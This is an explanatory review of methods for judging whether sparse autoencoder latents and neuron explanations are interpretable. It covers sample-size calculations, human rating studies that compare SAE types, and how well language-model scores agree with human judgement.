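It is better to report the two kinds of error separately. The explanation above has a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and researchers can estimate both from a balanced set of examples. Anyone can then combine them with the latent's firing rate to calculate how many of the predicted firings are real. Here only one in 11 is, which matters to anyone who wants to use the latent as an alarm.

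### How many latents, and how many ratings of each?

Suppose a rater finds 24 of 30 randomly chosen latents interpretable. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *q* in a sample of *n* latents is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{30}} \approx 0.14$$

The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 66% to 94%. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way takes a sample of about 250 latents. The required sample is nearly the same for a dictionary of 4,000 latents as for one of 16 million.

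Comparing two dictionaries requires more latents than judging one. With 30 latents from each, the shares of interpretable latents must differ by about 22 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true shares are 80% and 70%, researchers need about 290 latents from each dictionary for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A study with a fixed budget also has to choose between rating more latents and rating each one more carefully. If each of *n* latents gets *m* questions, the standard error of the average score is

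$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{n}}$$

where σ_b is how much the latents' true scores vary and σ_w is the noise in one answer. Suppose the latents' true accuracies on an intruder test average 65% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the researchers can afford 600 questions. The noise then has a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 − 0.25², or 0.165.

| Latents | Questions per latent | Standard error |
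|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 4.3 points |
| 120 | 5 | 2.8 points |
| 600 | 1 | 1.9 points |

Adding latents reduces both the noise in the answers and the error from variation between latents, while repeating questions about the same latents reduces only the noise. In a pilot by Colin and colleagues, 30 image units judged in full gave a steadier average than 80 units with three trials each on a single image.

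Asking several questions per latent can be better than asking one, because a rater may need time to study each new dashboard. If that takes five minutes and each question takes one, about four questions per latent is most efficient in this example. Ranking individual latents also requires many questions for each.

Rating more latents doesn't correct for how strict a rater is. In the 2022 ratings, one rater passed about half as many ordinary neurons as the other two did. If that rater had worked alone, judging ten thousand neurons would have given a very precise estimate of how many meet that one person's standards. Raters are a sample too, so a study needs several of them if its results are to generalise to other people.

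Random sampling is also less efficient than other ways of choosing latents when a few of them account for most of the firings. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes two standard methods for when labels are expensive and the cases of interest are rare. Stratified sampling groups similar items and samples each group separately. Importance sampling draws the most informative items more often and corrects for this afterwards.

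For the dictionary of 10,000 latents, stratifying by firing rate works well. Researchers could rate all 50 frequent latents and a random 100 of the others. If *a* and *b* are the shares they find interpretable in the two groups, the latent share is 0.005*a* + 0.995*b*, and the firing share is about 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. With *b* near 80%, the standard errors are about 4 points for the latent share and 2 for the firing share. A simple random sample of 150 latents has a 47% chance of containing no frequent latents, in which case it gives no information about half of the firings. Choosing latents by their importance to one task answers a question about that task, not the whole dictionary, and the ratings in *Sparse Feature Circuits* showed that it can raise the average considerably.

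### Making human judgement forty times cheaper

In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues apply importance sampling to the examples instead of the units. They test how well short explanations describe neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, over the whole activation range. For each explanation, they correlate the neuron's activation on each image with whether people say the image contains the concept in the explanation. Having people label all 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million.

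A small random sample won't do, because most concepts are rare. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, a sample of 180 will probably contain none. The ideal is to draw each image in proportion to how much it contributes to the correlation, but that depends on the labels the researchers don't yet have. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess the labels, and mixed in some uniform sampling:

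$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

Each image *x* is weighted by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability of being drawn under uniform sampling. An image drawn 100 times more often than it would be under uniform sampling therefore counts a hundredth as much. The uniform part of *q* gives every image some chance of being drawn and keeps all weights at or below 5. Without it, a single image that SigLIP had wrongly scored low could dominate the result.

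This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, but the reduction depends on how well the guide, SigLIP, detects the concept. With 180 images, the typical error fell from 68% of the true correlation to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly, but stayed at about 27% for concepts it could barely detect.

The second saving comes from combining noisy answers more sensibly. The team recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and estimated that they were wrong about 23% of the time. Errors at that rate swamp a rare concept. If 10 of 1,000 images show it, a worker will correctly tick about 8 and wrongly tick about 228. The team therefore computed the probability that the concept is present, given all the answers. When every worker has the same error rate η, the calculation reduces to

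$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{\text{yes} - \text{no}}$$

Suppose the concept has a 5% chance of being present before anyone looks. If two of three workers say yes, the probability rises to only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three yes votes raise it to 66%. If SigLIP instead sets the starting probability at 50%, two yes votes out of three raise it to 77%.

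This pooling cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three, and the two methods together cut the cost by a factor of about 40. Oikarinen and colleagues tested both methods in a simulation and on ten neurons whose concepts already had reliable labels, with nine workers rating each of 600 images per neuron. The main study then covered 100 neurons in each network and five ways of writing explanations, for a total of 1,000 explanations. Three workers judged 180 images for each explanation. The total cost was $2,160 ($2.16 per explanation) instead of about $90,000.

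Agreement among the workers was low, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten test neurons, their kappa was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the workers, so much of the disagreement came from the workers rather than the task. Vague explanations also contributed. For example, one program sometimes gave the explanation "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters cannot check against an image.

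The explanations did poorly. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged a correlation of only about 0.2, and it was the only one of the five designed to explain the whole activation range. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The team attributes this partly to these methods' focus on strongly activating images, which makes their explanations too specific. Explanations of a few neurons scored much higher, including one above 0.5 for a ViT-B-16 neuron that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats.

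The ranking of methods is less certain than the finding that scores were low, because SigLIP helped choose the images, supplied the starting probabilities and was part of the winning method. When the team used a flat starting probability of 5% instead, the winner's average correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.11, and its lead over CLIP-Dissect, an older and simpler method, was no longer statistically significant.

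The study covered neurons, and the researchers expect explanations based on top examples to work better for SAE latents, which more often have a single meaning. Their sampling method would also work for text if a language model replaced SigLIP. Even without a guide model, sampling images according to activation alone was much more efficient than sampling them uniformly. Checking each explanation costs $2.16, so checking 250 latents would cost $540, and checking all 16 million in the GPT-4 dictionary would cost about $35 million.

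## Do people rate one type of sparse autoencoder above another?

Researchers have not yet found a type of sparse autoencoder that people rate clearly above the others. In the two main rating studies, both from 2024, latents from four types got broadly similar ratings. But neither study was large enough to rule out a moderate difference, and the one that included standard sparse autoencoders came close to finding one.

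### How each type decides which latents are active

Every type first computes a number for each latent from the layer's activation. In a standard SAE, a latent is active whenever its number is above zero, and a penalty on the latents' total activation keeps most of them off. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent is on separately from how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the on/off part. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest numbers for each input, as in the dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets numbers below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

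The standard penalty has the side effect of making active latents too weak, which the newer types fix. Suppose a latent should have a value of 1 and the penalty adds 1 to the loss per unit of activation. Training then minimises (1 − *f*)² + *f*, where *f* is the latent's actual value, and the latent settles at ½.

Thresholds can also remove some of the weak activations that confuse raters. In a toy example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a latent's value before thresholding averages 2 when its concept is present and 0 when it is absent, with random variation around both. A standard SAE with a threshold of 0 fires on half of the inputs that lack the concept. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces this to about 16%, but a standard SAE then subtracts 1 from every value above the threshold, so a 2 becomes a 1. JumpReLU can use the higher threshold and still output 2.

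A type of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations better might still be harder to interpret, since training doesn't reward interpretability. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worried that a more flexible autoencoder could overfit, because it can make sudden jumps that the network doesn't make, but they saw no sign of this overall.

More latents fire on over 10% of tokens in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in Gated SAEs. *Jumping Ahead* reports that these latents tend to be less interpretable. They make up under 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents, so the 135 latents people rated per SAE type in that study probably included none of them.

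### Gated latents against standard ones

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and standard SAEs on two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The SAEs came from several layers and from three sites in each: the attention output, the residual stream and the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that contains the neurons). Five raters judged whether 150 latents from Pythia were interpretable, and seven judged 192 from Gemma, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No".

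The raters saw the latents in random order, without knowing the type of SAE, the site or the layer. However, because of a debugging issue, they rated the latents from Gemma's attention layers separately and so knew which site those came from. This probably did little harm, because they still didn't know which latents came from Gated SAEs.

The team matched each Gated latent with a standard one that had the same rater, model, layer and site, which gave 171 pairs. They counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2, and subtracted the standard latent's score from the Gated latent's. Because both scores in a pair came from the same rater, the subtraction cancels out most of the effect of that rater's strictness.

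Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), the same as if 13 in every 100 latents moved up by one label. A one-sided Wilcoxon–Pratt test, which takes into account the direction and rank of each difference, was used to check whether Gated latents were better. It gave p = .060, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The difference was not significant for either model on its own.

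The average hides a large difference between sites:

| Site | Mean advantage of Gated latents | 90% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | .003 |
| Attention output | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | .47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | .59 |

The MLP result would remain significant after a correction for testing three sites. But it is only a promising lead, because the breakdown by site was exploratory and the evidence that the sites differ is borderline (p = .047). *Jumping Ahead* also covered MLP outputs but had no standard SAEs, so its data can't be used to check the result.

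On Gemma, raters differed significantly in the labels they gave (p = .03) but not in how much they favoured Gated latents (p = .76), which is the situation pairing is designed for. On Pythia, there was weaker evidence that raters gave different labels (p = .13) and borderline evidence that some favoured Gated latents more than others (p = .05).

### Why this doesn't show that the types are equal

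Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasonably conclude that Gated latents are at least comparable to standard ones, but that they can't say whether Gated latents are better. The study doesn't rule out a difference, because a true advantage of 0.26 for Gated latents fits the data about as well as no advantage.

The confidence interval also lets us estimate how large the study should have been. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the mean, so the standard error was 0.13/1.645, or 0.079. Multiplying by √171 gives a standard deviation *s* of about 1.03 for the difference within a pair. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ with a one-sided test at 5%, the number of pairs must be

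$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.487 \times 1.03}{0.13}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

The study had 171 pairs, which gave it only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13. (This calculation treats the average difference as normally distributed, so the figure for a rank test would be slightly different.) At five minutes per latent, rating 390 pairs (780 latents) would take 65 hours, or 13 hours for each of five raters.

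Showing that two types are practically equal takes even more work. Researchers first have to choose a range of differences too small to matter, then collect enough ratings for the whole interval to fall inside it. If they chose 0.1 in either direction, they would need about 915 pairs for an 80% chance of success, even if the true difference were zero.

### Three types at matched sparsity

*Jumping Ahead* compares people's ratings of Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs under tighter controls. Each SAE was trained on activations from Gemma 2 9B and had about 131,000 latents. For each type, the researchers chose three SAEs at each of three sites in each of three layers, taking those whose average number of active latents was closest to 20, 75 and 150. This gave 81 SAEs.

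Each of the five raters judged whether one latent from every SAE was mostly monosemantic, seeing the latents in random order. This gave 405 ratings, 135 for each of the three SAE types. The types got similar shares of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No".

The matching makes this a fairer comparison than the Gated study, but it could still miss a sizeable difference. If about 60% of latents got a "Yes" and the ratings were independent, two types would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a single sparsity level, with 45 ratings per type, they would have to differ by about 29 points. The study therefore can't show whether one type is clearer when few latents are active and another when many are.

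We might also expect Gated and JumpReLU SAEs to get similar ratings. A Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE when its two parts share their weights, as they did in the 2024 work. The two types can still learn different latents, because they are trained to minimise different losses.

The researchers also had Gemini Flash score 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The model wrote an explanation of each latent from passages labelled with the latent's activations, then used the explanation to simulate activations. The score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations. On average, JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher than Gated ones, and TopK latents appeared to score slightly higher still, but scores varied far more within each type than between types.

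With about 50,000 latents per type, this ranking could be statistically reliable even if the differences in averages are too small to matter. Gemini Flash also made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, although without seeing the activations again, so an explanation could score well even if it fails on new passages. Like the overall human ratings, the averages pool SAEs with very different sparsity levels.

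### Newer types rarely get human ratings

Transcoders are the main exception. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activation, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) took 50 random latents from a transcoder for Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs. They shuffled the latents, rated each one by looking at the examples that activated it most strongly, and checked which dictionary each came from only after rating all 100.

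| Verdict | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

On the 0-to-2 scale of the Gated study, the transcoder's advantage is 0.12, almost the same as the Gated advantage but much less certain because there were so few latents. The share of interpretable latents was 6 percentage points higher for the transcoder, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points.

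A latent that fires on a single token regardless of context is very easy to interpret, so a type can get good ratings by learning many of them. Among the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to be of this kind. Leaving these out, 35 of the transcoder's 50 latents were interpretable, compared with 22 of the SAE's. This difference may matter more than the headline result and is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was not the study's main question, and the judges identified single-token latents by their impression of the examples.

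*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) finds a clearer advantage for transcoders, but it uses model-generated scores. Among dictionaries with the same number of latents, transcoders generally score higher at the same reconstruction error.

Human evidence is harder to find for BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) states that its evaluation did not directly assess human interpretability. It suggests that the latents are probably about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two methods are so similar. The three annotators in *C²R* worked on BatchTopK latents and a variant of them, but their job was to check a language model's scores.

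Matryoshka SAEs use the BatchTopK rule and also train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. For example, the first few thousand latents might have to reconstruct it without the rest. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), absorption tends to get worse in larger dictionaries, but Matryoshka SAEs are an exception, at least on tests involving the first letters of words. This is evidence about one known fault, but it doesn't show whether people find the latents clearer.

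Klotz and colleagues included Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs in their comparison with labelled images, but nobody rated the latents. The comparison fixed the number of active latents at 32 for the TopK family, while JumpReLU's number depended on its learned thresholds. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which proposes new TopK variants for image models, measures interpretability mainly with an automatic score, the similarity of the images that activate a latent most strongly. This score has the usual weakness of tests that ignore weaker activations.

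### Two language models as blind judges

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses a blind rating, but the raters are not people. The paper proposes a TopK SAE that takes up much less storage than an ordinary one. Each latent's direction can use only a small set of the coordinates of the layer's activation, picked at random before training, whereas in an ordinary dictionary it can use all of them. The dictionary needs 73 times fewer learned values when each latent uses 7 of 512 coordinates, and 2.6 times fewer when each uses 200.

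Restricting the directions like this could easily make the latents less clear. To test this, Mendoza-Smith had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o judge 25 latents from each of three dictionaries for Pythia-70M. For each latent, the judges saw a dashboard with an anonymous label from F01 to F75 and the 15 strongest examples, with the activating token highlighted. They scored the latent's coherence from 1 to 5 and either named the concept in up to three words or answered that there was no clear concept. Each judge rated every latent three times.

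| Dictionary | Mean coherence | 95% interval | Latents given a concept name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 3.59 | 3.21 to 3.96 | 100% |
| Expander, 200 coordinates | 3.72 | 3.34 to 4.06 | 96% |
| Expander, 7 coordinates | 2.83 | 2.43 to 3.27 | 84% |

The drop for the smallest dictionary is probably real. The other two are statistically indistinguishable, but with 25 latents each, they could still differ substantially. Combining their standard errors gives a range for the difference from about 0.4 points in favour of the ordinary dictionary to about 0.7 in favour of the Expander.

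The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.74, so they mostly agreed about which latents were coherent, but this doesn't show whether people would agree with them. The concept names are weaker evidence, because a model that names a concept for every latent in a dictionary with an average coherence of 3.59 may name patterns too readily, and there were no decoys to test this. Repeating the question three times also doesn't make up for the small number of latents.

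The comparison controls for firing rate better than most. All three dictionaries had 4,096 latents, with 64 active at a time, so the average firing rate in each was 1.6%. Mendoza-Smith also divided each dictionary's latents into quarters by firing rate and sampled from all four, which prevents one type from being rated higher just because its sample contained more of its rare latents. The rates within corresponding quarters could still differ between dictionaries.

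The ordinary SAE also learned its encoder and decoder separately, while the Expander SAEs used the same weights for both, so a difference in coherence might not come from the restricted directions alone. The comparison used only one training run of each type. In the same paper, 68% of the latents in one dense dictionary had no close match in another that differed only in its random starting point, so two dictionaries of the same type might well get different ratings. *Jumping Ahead* collected ratings across 27 SAEs of each type.

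### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The model, layer, site and training text should be the same for every type, and so should the raters and the display. Sparsity and dictionary size need just as much care, because together they determine how often the average latent fires:

$$\text{average firing rate} = \frac{L_0}{\text{number of latents}}$$

Comparing dictionaries of equal size isn't enough to isolate the effect of their type, because sparsity may also affect ratings. If two dictionaries each have 100,000 latents but one has an L0 of 50 and the other 100, the second dictionary's latents fire twice as often on average, and raters might prefer one dictionary for that reason alone. *CE-Bench* (2025), an automatic benchmark, compares 36 SAEs of six types that all have about 65,000 latents, but its scores also vary with sparsity.

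In the Gated study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents because Gated SAEs can take up to 50% more computation to train. That is sensible for someone with a fixed compute budget, but it means the ratings compare dictionaries of different sizes. The team also doesn't report matching the rated SAEs on L0.

A dictionary's stated size can be misleading when many of its latents are dead. On the residual stream after Gemma's layer 27, the standard SAEs had 196,608 latents and the Gated ones 131,072. But only 1% to 3% of the standard latents were alive, compared with 29% to 34% of the Gated ones. The standard SAEs therefore had at most about 6,000 working latents, while the Gated ones had at least 37,000.

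*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compares ordinary TopK SAEs with ones that start training from better-chosen directions. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, the ordinary SAE had about 16,000 dead latents and the other had about 4. Blinded ratings of 100 random latents, on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions), showed no significant difference in clarity. If the sample contained only live latents and the two types really are equally clear, the SAE with fewer dead latents has nearly twice as many clear ones, a difference that an average rating doesn't measure.

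When one type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations better than another at the same size and L0, researchers can't match the two on size, L0 and reconstruction all at once. If they match reconstruction, sparsity will differ, since Gated SAEs often need only about half as many active latents as standard ones to reconstruct activations equally well. Someone who wants to read the active latents on each token may prefer to match L0, while someone who needs a dictionary to preserve a certain amount of the model's behaviour should match reconstruction. Rating latents from each type at several sparsity levels would serve both, provided there are enough latents at each level to compare the types.

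## Can a language model's score stand in for human judgement?

Comparing several types of autoencoder at several sparsity levels takes thousands of judgements, so most researchers use language models as judges. The models' scores agree moderately well with people's judgements of which latents are clear, but nobody seems to have directly tested whether the scores also rank dictionaries as people would.

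### One model explains, another predicts

In the usual pipeline, a program first records a dictionary's activations on a large amount of text. A language model, the explainer, then reads passages on which one latent is active and writes a short explanation. A second model, the scorer, uses the explanation to predict where the latent will be active in other passages, without access to the activations. In Paulo and colleagues' version, the explainer is given 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. To compare ways of writing explanations, they tested each latent on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

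*SAEBench* (2025) uses the accuracy of these predictions as a latent's interpretability score, but the scorer tests the explanation of the latent. One of Paulo and colleagues' latents responds to food, especially leftovers. When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, it wrote an explanation about food that gave 89% accuracy. When it was given examples from the whole activation spectrum, it wrote a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to between 54% and 57%, close to chance. For a latent that responds to "buffer", examples from the whole spectrum worked better. The explanation based on the strongest examples alone left out words like "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy on whole passages was 74% instead of 93%.

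### Simulation

A simulation score is the correlation between a latent's true activations *a* on each token and the ones the scorer predicts, *s*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose a latent's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 3, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, even though the scorer missed the weaker activation.

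Simulation costs more than detection and can give high scores to explanations that are too broad. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with the open model Llama 3.1 70B costs between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation, depending on the method, and about $600 by detection. Broad explanations can score well because researchers usually run simulation mostly on passages that activate the latent. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given only the explanation "the word 'stop'" will predict most of the latent's activations correctly, and it will rarely be tested on a "stop" where the latent is off.

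### Detection on ten passages

In detection, the scorer only has to decide which passages contain an activation. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that fires on words such as "round", "circular" and "cylindrical", with the explanation that it responds to words for round shapes. The table shows how a test of that explanation might go on ten passages, using invented activations and answers.

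| Passage about | Latent active? | Scorer's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A watch with a circular silver rim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A crater with a circular structure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A drawing with two round holes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A round of peace talks | Yes, weakly | No | No |
| The eleventh round of a motorcycle race | No | Yes | No |
| A shop's refund policy | No | No | Yes |
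| A list of countries | No | No | Yes |
| Side effects of a medicine | No | No | Yes |
| A film award | No | No | Yes |
| A football coach | No | No | Yes |

The scorer is right about eight of the ten passages. It identifies three of the four activating passages (75%) and rejects five of the six non-activating passages (83%). Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, or 79%. EleutherAI uses it because its test sets contain more activating passages than non-activating ones.

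A vaguer explanation could score higher here. If the explanation were just "shapes", the scorer would probably reject the motorcycle race and get nine out of ten, because none of the non-activating passages mentions a square. Random passages rarely come close enough to a latent's meaning to expose an explanation that is too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite work in which a significant fraction of explanations did not distinguish a latent from others with similar directions.

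### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the scorer receives passages with some tokens highlighted and classifies the highlighting as correct or incorrect. For the latent above, highlighting "circular" in the sentence about the watch would be correct and highlighting "silver" would not. EleutherAI's test uses 70 activating passages per latent, 50 with the right tokens highlighted and 20 with random ones.

An explanation can get very different scores from different scoring methods. One of Paulo and colleagues' latents fires mostly on verbs in phrases like "is needed" and "is technically correct". Its explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. This scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the highlighted verbs fitted the description, but only 0.43 on detection, because nearly any passage contains such a verb. The explanation of a latent for web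 addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could easily recognise a highlighted address but couldn't predict which part the latent would fire on.

### The first check against people

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring. The team had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and then simulate each neuron from its explanation. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's.

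A high simulation score could come from wording that helps one model predict another but means nothing to a person. Bills and colleagues therefore had people compare explanations. People preferred the higher-scoring ones, and GPT-4 was still worse than people at simulating neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). However, preferring an explanation is a different task from using it to predict activations. A person can like an explanation because it is clear and fits the examples on the page, without knowing how often it would be wrong elsewhere. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons fired on all and only the text that matched their explanations, and found high error rates even among the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident.

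Later studies have rarely checked their scores against human judgement. A survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, finds that human evaluation is less common in mechanistic interpretability than in related areas of language research. They suggest this is partly because labelling a unit with several meanings is difficult and expensive. They also point out that a high simulation score could reflect the scorer's skill at matching patterns more than the quality of the explanation.

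### People rated the fit, models made predictions

Paulo and colleagues compared five kinds of model-generated score with human ratings of 81 explanations. People read an explanation alongside a passage and chose one of four options, from "not related to the text" to a statement that the explanation describes the activation of the tokens. They made about 700 such judgements, at least five per explanation, and each explanation's human score was its average rating. The rank correlations with these human scores were:

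| Model-generated score | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

(Surprisal measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the text of activating passages. Embedding measures how similar an explanation is to activating passages, according to a small model that represents text as numbers.)

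With 81 explanations, the 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.79 for fuzzing and about 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, so fuzzing's lead over detection is uncertain. Its lead over surprisal and embedding is more convincing.

The people and the scorer did different tasks, which could have raised or lowered the correlations. The highest rating refers to active tokens, so people presumably saw only passages on which the latent fired. If so, they could not have noticed that an explanation also fitted passages on which the latent did not fire, and "the word 'stop'" would have received the highest rating. Detection penalizes an explanation for this, at least when the test includes such a passage. Some of the disagreement between people and detection may therefore arise because detection catches a fault that people could not see.

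### Three annotators and thirty latents

Jin and colleagues had people do nearly the same task as the models. Three annotators each read a latent's activating passages, wrote an explanation of up to 30 words, and used it to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the latent. One language model wrote explanations from the same passages, and GPT-5-mini used those explanations to make predictions. The study covered 30 latents from ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders and a variant trained with the paper's new method.

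On average, 97.3% of an annotator's predictions matched the model's, and the latents' human and model scores had a correlation of 0.74. The match rate was between 97% and 98% for all three annotators, but the correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

Much of that match could have come from chance. Jin and colleagues used SAEBench's code, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes a SAEBench test set with 4 activating passages out of 14. If two judges each marked that share of the passages at random, they would match

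$$\left(\tfrac{4}{14}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{10}{14}\right)^2 \approx 59\%$$

of the time. Against that baseline, a match of 97.3% gives a kappa of about 0.93, which is still excellent.

People and the model also matched more often than they would have if both were usually right but made unrelated mistakes. GPT-5-mini predicted correctly about 92% of the time on larger samples of latents from the same kinds of autoencoder. If people were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent of the model's, the two would match on only 85% of passages (0.92² + 0.08²). They must therefore have made mostly the same mistakes, probably on passages where the latent fired for a reason that neither could have guessed from the examples. This is the best evidence so far that a model can replace a person on this task.

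The correlation of 0.74 is consistent with such a high match rate only if the latents had very similar scores, with a standard deviation of about 6 points out of 100, or less than one passage in fifteen. The correlation is also imprecise because there were only 30 latents, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

It would help to know how well the annotators agreed with each other. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) made that comparison for a different kind of explanation, one that describes why a language model sends a token to one of its specialised subnetworks and not another. Two people and a language model answered the same yes-or-no questions blind, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement between people is a better standard for the model than perfect agreement, which even a second person wouldn't reach.

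Other tests have produced similar levels of agreement. On Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, which doesn't require a written explanation of the latent, the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people correlated at about 0.84. Two blinded researchers also largely agreed about which of 40 explanations were plausible.

### Experts who scored below the machine

If a score is a good substitute for human judgement, explanations written by experts should do well on it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that such explanations scored badly when they tested Delphi, the software library EleutherAI built for this pipeline. They did the work in the autumn 2025 cohort of a mentored research programme.

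They first read Delphi's explanations of 50 latents from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 (38%) faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates a latent when the latent is better understood by what it makes the model write next. Three were unclear or far too long, including one that used 89 words to describe times and dates in formal event announcements. Only two were factually wrong, one of them for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u". An explanation had to meet five criteria to pass, which is a demanding standard, so 38% is not the share of explanations that are false. With 50 latents, the failure rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 51%.

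The two researchers then built a software agent that could form hypotheses about a latent, write test sentences and change the latent's activation while the model ran. They also recruited experts in mechanistic interpretability, who could run similar experiments through Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the explanations of 27 latents:

| Who wrote the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
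|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

(The post's summary gives the experts' result as 58% against 82% and 84%, but 58% is their detection score and the other two figures are averages over all three scores.)

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations were better and that the scorer failed to use them. For one latent, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. But every passage that fits the short explanation also fits the long one, so a competent judge using the long one would catch at least as many activating passages. It would do worse only by wrongly accepting passages with "thus far" or "to date", and those phrases are too rare in random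 text to lower the score by nearly 40 points, so the scorer must have misapplied the explanation. Another expert's explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5%. An uninformative explanation should score around 50%, so the scorer seems to have taken this one to mean nearly the opposite of what was true.

In a third case, the explanation did not suit the test. An expert wrote that a latent anticipates a next word related to applications, which may be exactly right. But in detection, the scorer has to decide whether the latent is active in a passage, and to use this explanation it would first have to guess what the model was about to predict. The expert's explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%.

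This doesn't show that all 27 of the experts' explanations were good. The researchers judged quality by their own criteria, and the experts wrote their explanations to meet those criteria. The nearly equal embedding scores suggest that the experts at least got the subject right. But in Paulo and colleagues' study, embedding scores had the weakest correlation with people's ratings. An expert might also have described rare, weak activations so thoroughly that even a human reader would lose track of the main pattern.

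To settle this, new human judges could do the detection task with both kinds of explanation. If they also predict worse with the experts' explanations, those explanations are poor, but if they predict well with them, the scorer is at fault. With 20 passages for each of the 54 explanations, this would take 1,080 judgements, fewer than Jin and colleagues' annotators made.

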